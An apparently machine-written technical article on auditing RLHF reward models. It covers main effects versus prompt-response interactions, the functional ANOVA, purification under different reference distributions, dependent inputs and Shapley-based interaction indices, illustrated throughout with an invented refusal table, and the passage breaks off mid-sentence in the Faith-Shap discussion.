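# Main effects and interactions in reward models, and what additive assumptions hide

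## Reward models, main effects and interactions

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, the score r(x,y). Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model is trained to reproduce their choices. A language model is then trained on the reward model's scores for new responses that no person has read.

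*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as the place where AI systems encode human values most directly, so anyone who wants to know which values went into a chatbot has good reason to audit the reward model behind it. Auditors often write the score as a sum of one part that depends only on the response and another that depends on the prompt and response together. The terms for these parts come from the statistics of designed experiments. A factor's main effect is its average contribution, and an interaction is whatever depends on the combination of factors.

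### Training on comparisons

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the standard procedure for this method (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of response that scored well. A growing share of computing now goes into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but reward models are still used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes their use across instruction following, reasoning and safety.

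Reward models train on comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions change, and suggested checking a current source. The person chose the longer answer. The two answers differ in accuracy, length and tone, but the reward model trains only on the choice, which does not show which of these differences led to it.

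To get from choices to scores, most developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on the same prompt x:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference inside it is the reward gap. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)) over the data, which pushes the score of the chosen response y_c above that of the rejected response y_r. This quantity depends only on the reward gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and anything a prompt adds equally to all its responses cancels out.

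The network is usually a language model in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts the next word with a small linear layer. The score is then r(x,y) = η·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is the network's internal summary of the text (a list of 4,096 numbers in a model such as LLaMA 7B) and η is a list of weights. The score is linear in φ, but it need not be the sum of a term for the prompt and a term for the response, because the network computes φ from both as one sequence. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require such a sum either.

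### From scores to behaviour

In the reinforcement learning step, the language model does not simply chase the highest score. A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a language model that maximised it without restraint would find its flaws. As Liu and colleagues set it out, developers therefore maximise

average of r(x,y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the same model before this step, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π_ref. The number τ sets the price of drifting.

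When there are only two possible responses, training to the best trade-off adds the reward gap, divided by τ, to the log-odds of giving the first response rather than the second. With τ = 2, a gap of 6 adds 3 to the log-odds, so a language model that gave the first response half the time before training gives it about 95% of the time afterward. The gap on a given prompt therefore drives what the language model learns to do on that prompt, and an audit of the reward model is useful to the extent that it gets those gaps right.

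### The refusal table

Refusal makes a good test case, since whether a refusal is a good response depends so plainly on the request. *RM-Bench* (2024), another benchmark for reward models, pairs harmful prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" with prompts that only sound alarming, such as "How to kill an enemy in Video Game?". Take one prompt of each sort and two responses, a refusal and a helpful answer, and suppose that an invented reward model gives these scores:

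| | Refuse | Comply | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Benign prompt | −2 | +4 | 1 |
| Column mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Most people would call this reward model sensible. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores imply a 99.8% probability that a person prefers the refusal on the harmful prompt and a 0.2% probability on the benign one.

Now split each score into four terms:

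r(x,y) = m + a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)

The first term, m, is the overall mean, here 0.5. The prompt offset a(x) is the average score of responses to a prompt minus m. The harmful row averages 0 and the benign row averages 1, so the offsets are −0.5 and +0.5. The context-free part b(y) is the main effect of the response, its average score over the prompts minus m. Refusing averages (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 and complying also averages 0.5, so both main effects are 0. The context-dependent part c(x,y), the interaction, is what remains of the score after subtracting the other three terms. For the harmful prompt, it is 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = +3 for refusing and −3 for complying. For the benign prompt, it is −3 for refusing and +3 for complying.

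An auditor who reported only main effects would say that this reward model neither rewards nor penalizes refusal. The arithmetic would be correct, but two quite different models would produce the same report. One scores both responses to the harmful prompt 0 and both responses to the benign prompt 1, so refusing never changes the score. The other reverses every interaction term, so it scores the bomb recipe +3 and the refusal −3, and on the video game question it scores the refusal +4 and the answer −2. All three models have the same mean, prompt offsets and main effects. A language model that starts with a 50% refusal rate on both prompts and is trained on the original reward model with τ = 2 ends up refusing the harmful prompt 95% of the time and the benign one 5% of the time. Training on the reversed model swaps these rates, and training on the model without interactions leaves both at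 50%.

A score is additive when every c(x,y) is zero, that is, when switching from complying to refusing changes the score by the same amount whatever the prompt. *Chapter 5 Supplemental Text Material*, a companion to a textbook on experimental design, gives a check based on the fact that any three cells of a square in an additive table determine the fourth. In the refusal table, this rule predicts a score of −3 − 2 − 4 = −9 for refusing the harmful prompt, but the actual score is +3. The companion text also points out that some interactions result from the measuring scale. For example, when two factors multiply, taking logarithms makes them additive. No rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the refusal table additive, because refusing scores higher than complying in one row and lower in the other.

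The same text has an example with an interaction of −29 and a main effect of 1, but adds that this does not happen often and that interactions are typically no larger than main effects. There is little reason to apply that rule of thumb to reward models, because their task is to judge whether an answer suits a question. *Poolwise* (2026) found that the effect of the match between a response and its own prompt was 4 to 18 times the effect of the response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), however, swapped in unrelated prompts and found that one model's reward gaps stayed centred near their original values. The relative size of main effects and interactions therefore has to be measured for each model.

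For refusal itself, *RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, offers something close to a real refusal table. It tests models on XSTest, a set of prompts that a system should refuse and of harmless prompts with alarming words in them, and reports how often each model scores the right response higher. Those accuracies convert easily into the share of cases in which a model scores the refusal higher:

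| Model | Safety average | Refusal wins, should refuse (%) | Refusal wins, should respond (%) | Equal-weight mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.2 | 97.4 | 6.4 | 51.9 |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 83.9 | 85.7 | 9.6 | 47.7 |
| stablelm-2-12b-chat | 82.6 | 91.6 | 43.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 76.3 | 80.5 | 58.4 | 69.5 |
| UltraRM-13b | 54.3 | 66.2 | 5.2 | 35.7 |

The last column is only a rough analogue of a main effect, because the table gives shares of choices rather than scores and the responses differ from prompt to prompt. Starling-RM-34B separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, yet its mean is close to 50%, as it would be for a model choosing at random. The column does show that the Qwen model leans towards refusal and UltraRM-13b towards compliance. The tulu and stablelm models differ by little more than a point on the benchmark's own safety average, which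 also draws on other sets of harmful prompts, but the stablelm model favours refusal on harmless prompts more than four times as often as the tulu model.

Developers already treat the rows separately in training. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of a score from a reward model that favours helpful answers and a score from GPT-5-mini, a language model that judges whether the response is a refusal. A refusal penalty for harmless prompts is an interaction that developers add deliberately.

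### Why auditors want additive summaries

Despite these problems, main effects remain attractive for practical reasons. The first is that they are short enough to report. A table of 1,000 prompts by 1,000 responses has a million scores. If the scores are additive, 1,999 numbers reproduce the whole table, and an auditor who cares about a handful of features, such as refusal, length or flattery, can report one number for each. A regulator or a safety team can read a report like that, but not the full table.

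Main effects also help in comparing reward models, whose raw scores do not share a zero or a unit. *RewardBench* found few models whose scores centred on 0, and the shapes of the distributions differed widely. Main effects take out the overall mean, and dividing by the spread of the scores puts models on something like a common scale. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 or 256,000 depending on the model, as a one-word reply to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, and found large differences among ten reward models with similar training. The rankings also depended on context, since the models separated positive words more finely than negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed that pattern.

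Assuming additivity also reduces the work of an audit. If additivity holds, an auditor can score a fraction of the cells and calculate the rest. Even where it fails, a random sample of prompts is enough to estimate an average, while mapping an interaction means scoring many responses under many prompts and deciding which combinations matter. Looking inside the network is not yet an easy substitute. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this purpose, researchers built nearly all the existing tools for models that generate text, and the tools end by projecting onto a vocabulary, a step that reward models lack. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), still lists the interpretation of reward models among directions for future work.

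### Uniqueness, data and values

Whether an additive summary deserves trust depends on three questions that are easy to run together.

The four scores in the refusal table do not by themselves determine a main effect of 0. With the same mean and prompt offsets, the same scores result if b is +3 for refusing and −3 for complying, and c is 0 for both responses to the harmful prompt, −6 for refusing the benign one and +6 for complying with it. An auditor using this split would report a strong main effect in favor of refusal. The two splits follow different conventions. The first makes the interactions average to zero along every row and column, whereas the second uses the harmful prompt as the baseline. Even under the averaging convention, weighting the prompts differently would change the main effect. Mao and colleagues also divide the reward into a prompt-free and a prompt-related part, but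 they define the prompt-free part differently. They argue that averaging a response's score over prompts fails to capture the model's preference based on the response alone.

An auditor who has the reward model can measure interactions between prompt and response by running it to score any response under any prompt. Recorded human comparisons alone don't allow this, because people compare responses to the same prompt, and a given pair rarely appears under a second one. Mao and colleagues observe that a reward model could widen the score gap between the responses in every training pair while ignoring the prompts. An additive model can therefore fit such data well, but that doesn't show that people's preferences are additive.

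Even if everyone agrees on a convention and the estimate is exact, a main effect is an average over prompts, and it may not match what people mean by a value. The main effect of refusing is 0 here, but a person who would never explain how to build a bomb and is happy to help with a video game has a definite view on refusal, which depends on the request. For other features, the average may come much closer to a value. If insults lower the score by about the same amount on every prompt, their main effect describes the model well. One way to tell the cases apart is to check what the main effect predicts about a language model trained on the scores. For the refusal table, it predicts no change in behaviour on either prompt, but training would raise the refusal rate by 45 percentage points on one prompt and lower it by 45 on the other.

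## The functional ANOVA of a reward

At least two splits reproduce all four scores in the refusal table. One gives refusing a main effect of 0 and the other a main effect of +3. The functional ANOVA is the usual way to choose between such splits. It writes a function as the sum of a mean, main effects and interactions, under constraints that only one split satisfies. The name comes from the analysis of variance, a method for comparing group averages in experiments, but the functional ANOVA breaks down a function that an auditor can already evaluate, such as a trained reward model.

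### Averages and variance shares

Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for functions of independent random inputs, and Ilya Sobol used it to define measures of input importance in the early 1990s. Charles Stone extended it to dependent inputs in 1994. Giles Hooker turned Stone's version into an optimization problem in 2007, and *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) starts from that problem.

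Suppose an auditor draws prompts and responses independently from a reference distribution, which puts a weight on every prompt and a weight on every response. Hoeffding's formula then defines the four terms as in the refusal table, but with weighted averages:

m = E[r(x,y)]

a(x) = E[r | x] − m

b(y) = E[r | y] − m

c(x,y) = r(x,y) − m − a(x) − b(y)

Here E[r | y] averages over the prompts and E[r | x] over the responses. With more than two inputs, the term for a group of inputs is likewise the average of the function given those inputs, minus the terms for every smaller group inside it.

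When the terms are built this way, the prompt offsets and the response main effects each average to zero, and the interaction averages to zero along every row and every column. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, restate the classical result that only one decomposition meets these zero-mean constraints when the inputs are independent.

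The constraints also make the terms orthogonal, which means that the product of any two of them averages to zero. Take b and c. For a fixed response, b(y) is a constant and c averages to zero over the prompts, so their product averages to zero as well. With no cross terms left, the variance of the score splits cleanly:

Var(r) = Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(c)

Dividing each piece by Var(r) gives the Sobol indices, which are shares of variance that add up to 1. In the refusal table, with equal weights, the variance is 9.25. The prompt offset contributes 0.25, the response 0, and the interaction 9, or 97%. An auditor could reasonably drop the offset, since it cancels out of every reward gap, and the interaction would then account for all the remaining variance.

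The mathematics does not determine whether main effects account for a large or small share of the variance. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) decomposes classifiers trained on several public datasets. Main effects accounted for practically all the variance for a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, 45% for Connect-4 positions, and 0.3% for poker hands, where a card's value depends almost entirely on the other cards.

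### Moving mass between the terms

Without constraints, we can add any function h(y) of the response to its main effect, subtract it from the interaction, and leave every score unchanged, so the main effect can be any function of the response. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) calls this moving mass and points out that it allows contradictory readings of the same model. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ seems to have two main effects and an interaction, but it equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) − 1, which seems to have an interaction and no main effects.

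The problem also occurs in practice. Lengerich and colleagues fitted a tree-based model to Californian house prices, and its raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The interaction had absorbed main effects of the two coordinates, which reflected the effect of Los Angeles and San Francisco on prices.

Their remedy is an algorithm called purification, which can start from any split and leaves every score unchanged. It subtracts the weighted mean of each row of the interaction table from that row and adds it to the row's main effect. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column mean is zero. Finally, it moves whatever mean remains in the main effects into the overall mean.

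The split of the refusal table that used the harmful prompt as its baseline, shown at the top of the table below, makes a convenient starting point. The interaction already averages to zero for each prompt. With equal weights on the two prompts, the "refuse" column has a mean of −3 and the "comply" column a mean of +3. Moving these into the main effects, which started at +3 and −3, brings both to 0. If 90% of the prompts are benign, the column means are −5.4 and +5.4 instead, and more mass moves:

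| | b: refuse | b: comply | c: harmful, refuse | c: harmful, comply | c: benign, refuse | c: benign, comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −6 | +6 |
| Purified, equal weights | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Purified, 90% benign | −2.4 | +2.4 | +5.4 | −5.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

One pass over the rows and columns is enough here. Other weightings can take several passes, though in simulations by Lengerich and colleagues the first pass moved almost all of the mass.

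### The choice of reference distribution

The last two rows of that table come from the same reward model, and purification gave a unique answer both times. The answers differ because the weights do. Write p for the share of harmful prompts. Refusing beats complying by 6 points on those and loses by 6 on the rest, so

b(refuse) − b(comply) = 6p − 6(1 − p) = 12p − 6

| Prompts | Refusing minus complying | Response's share of variance, offsets dropped | Interaction's share |
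|---|---|---|---|
| 90% benign | −4.8 | 64% | 36% |
| Half and half | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 90% harmful | +4.8 | 64% | 36% |

An auditor could therefore correctly report that this reward model penalizes refusal, ignores it or rewards it on average, depending on the mixture of prompts. The variance shares, such as "the response accounts for 64% of the variance", also depend on that mixture as much as on the network. The weights on the responses matter less. As long as prompts and responses are independent, changing those weights shifts the zero point of b but doesn't change the difference in b between any two responses.

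Lengerich and colleagues saw the same thing with an imitation of COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending and informs bail decisions in the United States. They purified additive models with interactions under three weightings: uniform, the observed data, and a mixture of the two. The strength of the main effects varied considerably between weightings, and they report that the sign occasionally changed too. They conclude that the right weights are those of the true data distribution, which is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) likewise defines its decomposition relative to a chosen measure, and uses the observed data.

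For a reward model, "the true data distribution" could mean the prompts on which people compared responses or the prompts on which a language model will later train. If 2% of the first set and 30% of the second are harmful, the main effect of refusing relative to complying is −5.76 on the first and −2.4 on the second. The second set is better for predicting what training will do, because those are the prompts on which the scores will have an effect.

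### Dependent prompts and responses

So far the auditor has drawn prompts and responses independently, but in real conversations the two are related, since refusals mostly follow harmful requests. If the auditor takes the averages in Hoeffding's formula over real data, the formula no longer properly separates main effects from interactions.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a compact demonstration. Let x₁ and x₂ be Gaussian variables with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. This function is additive by construction. The average of x₂ given x₁ is ρx₁, so the formula gives

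f₁ = (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁

f₂ = (β₂ + β₁ρ)x₂

f₁₂ = −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂

Each main effect includes part of the other variable's effect because the two are correlated, so the formula produces a spurious interaction term that cancels the double counting. With both coefficients at 1 and ρ = 0.5, the mean squares of the three terms add up to 5.25, while the variance of f is only 3. Chastaing and colleagues found the same inflation by simulation. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with correlated inputs, the ordinary Sobol indices were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, which add up to 1.7 rather than the 1 expected of shares.

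The solution, which goes back to Stone and Hooker, is to replace full orthogonality with a weaker condition, hierarchical orthogonality. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2013) describe it in *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables*: two components must be orthogonal whenever the variables of one are a subset of the variables of the other. For a reward, the interaction must be orthogonal to every function of the prompt and to every function of the response, but a(x) and b(y) may correlate with each other. The sum m + a(x) + b(y) is then the best additive approximation to the score by least squares, weighted by how often each pair occurs. In Owen and Prieur's example, that approximation is f itself, so the spurious interaction disappears.

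Suppose that 40% of the pairs in a dataset are refusals of the harmful prompt, 40% are answers to the benign one, and each of the other two combinations makes up 10%. Refusals then average 2.0 and answers 2.6, so the naive formula gives a penalty of 0.6 for refusing. The hierarchical split gives a main effect of 0, with prompt offsets of −0.5 and +0.5. The apparent penalty arises because refusals mostly go with the harmful prompt, whose responses score lower on average in this dataset. The interaction is +1.2 on the two common pairs and −4.8 on the two rare ones. In any two-by-two table, its size is inversely proportional to the frequency of the pair, because the additive part fits common pairs more closely than rare ones.

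Because a and b can now correlate, Chastaing and colleagues include covariances as well as variances in the variance shares. The shares then sum to 1 again, but individual shares can be negative. Owen and Prieur object that an input on which the function does not depend would have a share of 0 and so rank above an input that matters but has a negative share. They prefer the Shapley value, which is never negative when it is used to divide explained variance.

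### When the split exists and is unique

The 2011 paper by Chastaing and colleagues proves that a unique hierarchical split exists if the joint density of the inputs is everywhere at least some fixed fraction M of what it would be under independence. Owen and Prieur point out how restrictive this condition is. It rules out holes, which are combinations that never occur although each half occurs separately, and even correlated Gaussian variables don't satisfy it.

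*Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) requires only two milder conditions. First, no group of inputs may be a function of another group, unless it is part of that group. Second, a matrix describing the dependence between groups must be positive definite. For every two groups, it records the highest correlation that functions of the two can reach after removing what the groups share. With only a prompt and a response, the second condition means that no function of the prompt may correlate perfectly, or arbitrarily close to perfectly, with a function of the response. Two Gaussian variables satisfy this whenever their correlation lies strictly between −1 and 1.

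The same paper proves that Hoeffding's formula gives the right terms only if the inputs are mutually independent. It also cautions that the split is unique once one requires each new term to be orthogonal to the lower-order ones, but that a different requirement could lead to a different split.

The two 2026 papers by Ferrere and colleagues make the conditions more concrete. The one on continuous inputs assumes that the inputs lie in a box and that their density stays between two positive constants. Ferrere and colleagues then construct an explicit set of building blocks for the terms and prove that the split is unique and stable, so that a small change in the function makes only a small change in its terms. For categorical inputs, they reduce the decomposition to a system of linear equations, which has a single solution if and only if every combination of categories has positive probability.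 They note that if two yes-or-no inputs always agree, the choice of which one to credit is arbitrary. They regard this as a property of the data rather than a defect of their method, and say that any additive decomposition would share it.

They also work through a two-by-two case with one empty cell, where main effects alone can reproduce any function. The refusal table shows how badly this can mislead. A dataset of well-behaved conversations might lack the cell in which the model complies with the harmful request. The other three scores are 4 for complying with the harmless request, −2 for refusing it, and 3 for refusing the harmful one. An additive model fits them perfectly, with refusal lowering the score by 6 and a harmful prompt raising it by 5. It therefore predicts a score of 3 + 6 = 9 for a bomb recipe, which the reward model actually scores at −3.

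### Natural pairs and crossed pairs

Text is close to the worst case for these theorems because a long answer usually reveals its question. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict a numerical summary of the prompt from the response alone, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. In the best result, the decoder's prediction was more accurate from the response people had preferred than from a stylistic rewrite of it in 87.7% of test cases. The preferred response gave a more accurate prediction than the rejected response to the same prompt no more often than chance, as expected if both carry about the same amount of information about the prompt.

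Those figures don't measure how often one could recover the exact prompt, but the difficulty arises even without a sophisticated decoder. In a finite dataset, long responses almost never repeat, so each response y appears under a single prompt x(y), which can be found by looking up the response. Every score in the data then equals r(x(y), y), a function of the response alone.

One valid split puts everything into b(y) and sets both the offset and the interaction to zero. Another takes any function of the prompt that averages to zero, calls it the offset, and subtracts it from b. Hierarchical orthogonality doesn't determine which split to use. It requires the interaction to be orthogonal to every function of the response, and every function on these data is a function of the response, so the interaction must be zero and the "context-free" part b absorbs all of the context. This holds for any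 reward model, including the reversed one that scores the bomb recipe above the refusal. The difference in b between two responses to the same prompt is the reward gap, but the difference between responses to different prompts is arbitrary. Hoeffding's formula doesn't help either, because it gives an interaction of −a(x), the negative of the prompt offset, for every reward model.

The alternative is to cross the data by pairing every prompt with every response and weighting prompts and responses independently. This makes the decomposition unique again, but 1,000 prompts with one response each make a million pairs, of which 999,000 are mismatched. The main effect of the answer about the South African president would be almost entirely its average score as a reply to unrelated questions.

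*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness in partial dependence plots, a common tool that averages a model's predictions in this way. When inputs are correlated, the average includes unrealistic combinations of them, on which a flexible model may behave erratically. Reward models are very flexible, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt do little to constrain the scores of mismatched prompt-response pairs.

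Crossing prompts with responses can also make the most important effect look small, because most of the crossed pairs are mismatched. For example, a reward might give 10 points to a response paired with its own prompt and 0 otherwise, plus a quality score that depends only on the response and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Over the million crossed pairs, matching contributes a variance of about 0.1 and quality contributes 0.25, so the response's main effect accounts for 71% of the total. If matched and mismatched pairs had equal weight, matching would contribute 25 and the main effect would account for 1%.

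### Intermediate choices

An obvious compromise is to mix the two, using mostly natural pairs and some crossed ones. Chastaing and colleagues prove that, for two inputs, mixing in any positive share of independent pairs satisfies their condition, provided that each input keeps its overall distribution. The mixture does give a unique answer, but the answer depends on the mixture. Suppose that 10% of prompts are harmful, and that in the natural data the language model refuses all of these and answers all the others:

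| Share of crossed pairs | Refusing minus complying |
|---|---|
| 100% | −4.8 |
| 50% | −1.6 |
| 10% | −0.25 |

As the crossed share shrinks towards zero, the difference does too, and the guarantee of stability weakens. Under the bound in the 2011 paper, the terms can have a total mean square up to 40 times that of their sum when the crossed share is 50%, and up to about 7,400 times when it is 10%. These are worst cases, but they mean that small errors in the scores could produce large errors in the main effects.

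Natural data contain some odd pairs, because language models sometimes comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, but the main effect of refusing then depends on which mistake is more common. If the two sensible combinations make up 45% of the data each, compliance with harmful requests 9%, and refusal of harmless ones 1%, the hierarchical split gives refusing an advantage of 4.6 points. If the 9% and the 1% are swapped, refusing has a disadvantage of 4.6 points, although the reward model's scores are the same. This happens because the additive fit estimates the difference between refusing and complying mainly from whichever type of prompt has a fair number of both responses.

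Herbinger and colleagues discuss two other methods. One, accumulated local effects, avoids unrealistic combinations by making small changes to an input, starting from values that occur in the data, and adding up the resulting differences in the output. This works well for a feature such as length, because an editor can change a response one sentence at a time without making it absurd. It works poorly for refusal, because no series of small steps leads from a recipe to a refusal. Even for length, the steps from 50 to 60 words and from 500 to 510 words come from different prompts, so the accumulated curve may not describe any single prompt.

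Regional effects divide the cases into groups within which a feature has nearly the same effect. In the paper's example, the hour of the day affects bicycle rentals differently on working days and on other days, and a single average curve hides this. Applied to the refusal table, the method would separate harmful from benign prompts and give an effect of +6 for one group and −6 for the other. Those numbers are accurate and useful, and they no longer depend on the proportion of harmful prompts. But they are not context-free, because the prompt determines which number applies. If every prompt needs its own group, the auditor needs the full table again.

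The dilemma eases for responses that fit many prompts. Lu and colleagues noticed that their decoder can classify safe refusals as off-topic, and they switched off its influence on training where this problem was worst. For an audit, it is useful that refusals fit many prompts. A language model might write "I can't help with that" under thousands of different prompts, so crossing it with those prompts creates few absurd pairs, and its average score over a stated set of them is well defined and realistic. The same goes for "yes", "I don't know" and a request for clarification. An answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa is a sensible reply to only a handful of prompts. Its average over those prompts is realistic but hardly context-free, and its average over all prompts mostly measures how the reward model scores an irrelevant answer.

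## Shapley values and Shapley interaction indices

The functional ANOVA separates main effects from interactions, but many popular explanations of a model's output give one number per input and no interaction terms. The best-known explanations of this kind use the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. When two inputs interact, the rule gives each half of the interaction.

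### The refusal table as a game

A cooperative game has d players and a function v that gives the worth of every group of players, called a coalition. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) explains how SHAP, a popular method from 2017, turns a prediction into a game whose players are the model's inputs. The auditor chooses a target case to explain and a baseline to compare it with. Inputs in the coalition take their target values, the rest keep their baseline values, and v is the model's output for this mixture.

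The Shapley value of input i is a weighted average of what i adds to each coalition S that lacks it:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Equivalently, the Shapley value of player i is the average change in v when i joins, taken over all orders in which the players can join one at a time. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, call them efficiency (the values add up to the total change in v), symmetry (interchangeable players get equal values), dummy (a player that never changes v gets zero) and linearity (the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game).

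In the refusal table the players are the prompt and the response. Take refusing the harmful prompt as the target and answering the benign one as the baseline:

| Taken from the target | Pair scored | Score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | benign, comply | +4 | 0 |
| Prompt | harmful, comply | −3 | −7 |
| Response | benign, refuse | −2 | −6 |
| Both | harmful, refuse | +3 | −1 |

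Switching the response from complying to refusing lowers the score by 6 if the response changes before the prompt, and raises it by 6, from −3 to +3, if it changes after. The Shapley value of the response is the average of these two effects, 0, even though the switch moves the score by 6 points on either prompt. Changing the prompt lowers the score by 7 if the prompt changes first and raises it by 5 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is −1.

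This zero matches the response's main effect. With two players and one baseline, the Shapley value of the response is the effect of refusing averaged over the two prompts, which equals the difference in b between refusing and complying under equal weights. The other two reward models with the table's main effects, the one with no interactions and the one that prefers the bomb recipe, therefore also get −1 for the prompt and 0 for the response.

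### Harsanyi dividends

John Harsanyi's dividends, from 1963, show where the 6 points went. The dividend w(A) of a coalition is its worth minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. In the refusal game the prompt has a dividend of −7, the response −6, and the pair −1 + 7 + 6 = 12. The Shapley value then has a much simpler formula:

φᵢ = sum of w(A)/|A| over all coalitions A that contain i

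The prompt gets −7 + 6 = −1 and the response gets −6 + 6 = 0. Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, give a short proof that Shapley values split each dividend equally among the members of its group. They treat each dividend as a separate game in which only the complete group A earns anything. The members of A are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Players outside A get nothing, and linearity allows us to add the games up.

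The equal division can mislead someone auditing a reward model. The prompt offset cancels out of reward gaps, so an auditor who drops it might also ignore the credit that goes to the prompt. But that credit includes 6 of the 12 points of interaction, which do not cancel.

Replacing the single baseline with many connects dividends with the functional ANOVA. Herren and colleagues show that the Shapley values for several baselines are the average of the values for each one. If the baselines come from a reference distribution with independent inputs, the dividends are the functional ANOVA terms. For refusing the harmful prompt, with equal weights, the prompt gets its offset of −0.5 plus half of the interaction of 3, for a total of 1. The response gets the other half, 1.5. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend this formula to newcomers as more intuitive than the usual definition.

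Art Owen applied the same division to variance in 2014, giving each input its own Sobol share plus an equal part of the share of every interaction it belongs to. The refusal table has a variance of 9.25, of which the response gets 4.5 and the prompt 4.75. This at least shows that the response matters, but not that the direction of its effect depends on the prompt.

### Four interaction indices

An interaction index also gives numbers to groups of inputs. Its building block is the discrete derivative, which for a pair measures the joint effect of i and j when the inputs in T are already present:

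δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For larger groups S, δ_S v(T) follows the same alternating pattern, adding or subtracting the worth of T combined with each subset of S. The refusal game has no third player, so T is empty and every index below assigns the pair a value of 12. The indices can differ only when an auditor divides the text into three or more parts.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed the Shapley interaction index in 1999. It averages the derivative over all contexts:

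I(S) = Σ_T [|T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)!] · δ_S v(T)

For single inputs, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value. It keeps the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms and adds a recursive axiom. This axiom requires the interaction of i and j to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. The index does not satisfy efficiency, because the values for single inputs already sum to the total before any interactions are added.

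Dhamdhere and colleagues wanted efficiency back. Their Shapley-Taylor index requires the auditor to choose a maximum order k, the size of the largest group that gets a number:

I(S) = δ_S v(∅) for groups smaller than k

I(S) = (k/d) Σ_T δ_S v(T) / C(d − 1, |T|) for groups of size k

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Instead of the recursive axiom, they require that larger interactions affect only the terms of size k.

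The n-Shapley values, from Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use the Grabisch-Roubens index for groups of size n and correct the smaller groups so that everything adds up again. At n = 2 the correction subtracts half of each pair's interaction from each of its members:

Φᵢ = φᵢ − ½ Σⱼ I({i,j})

In general, raising the order from n − 1 to n changes the value of each smaller group S by the Bernoulli number B_(n−|S|) times the sum of I over all groups of size n that contain S. These values satisfy the efficiency axiom but not the recursive axiom.

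Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the fact that the Shapley value is also the solution to a regression problem. Their index chooses the numbers E_T, for groups of size up to ℓ, that minimize

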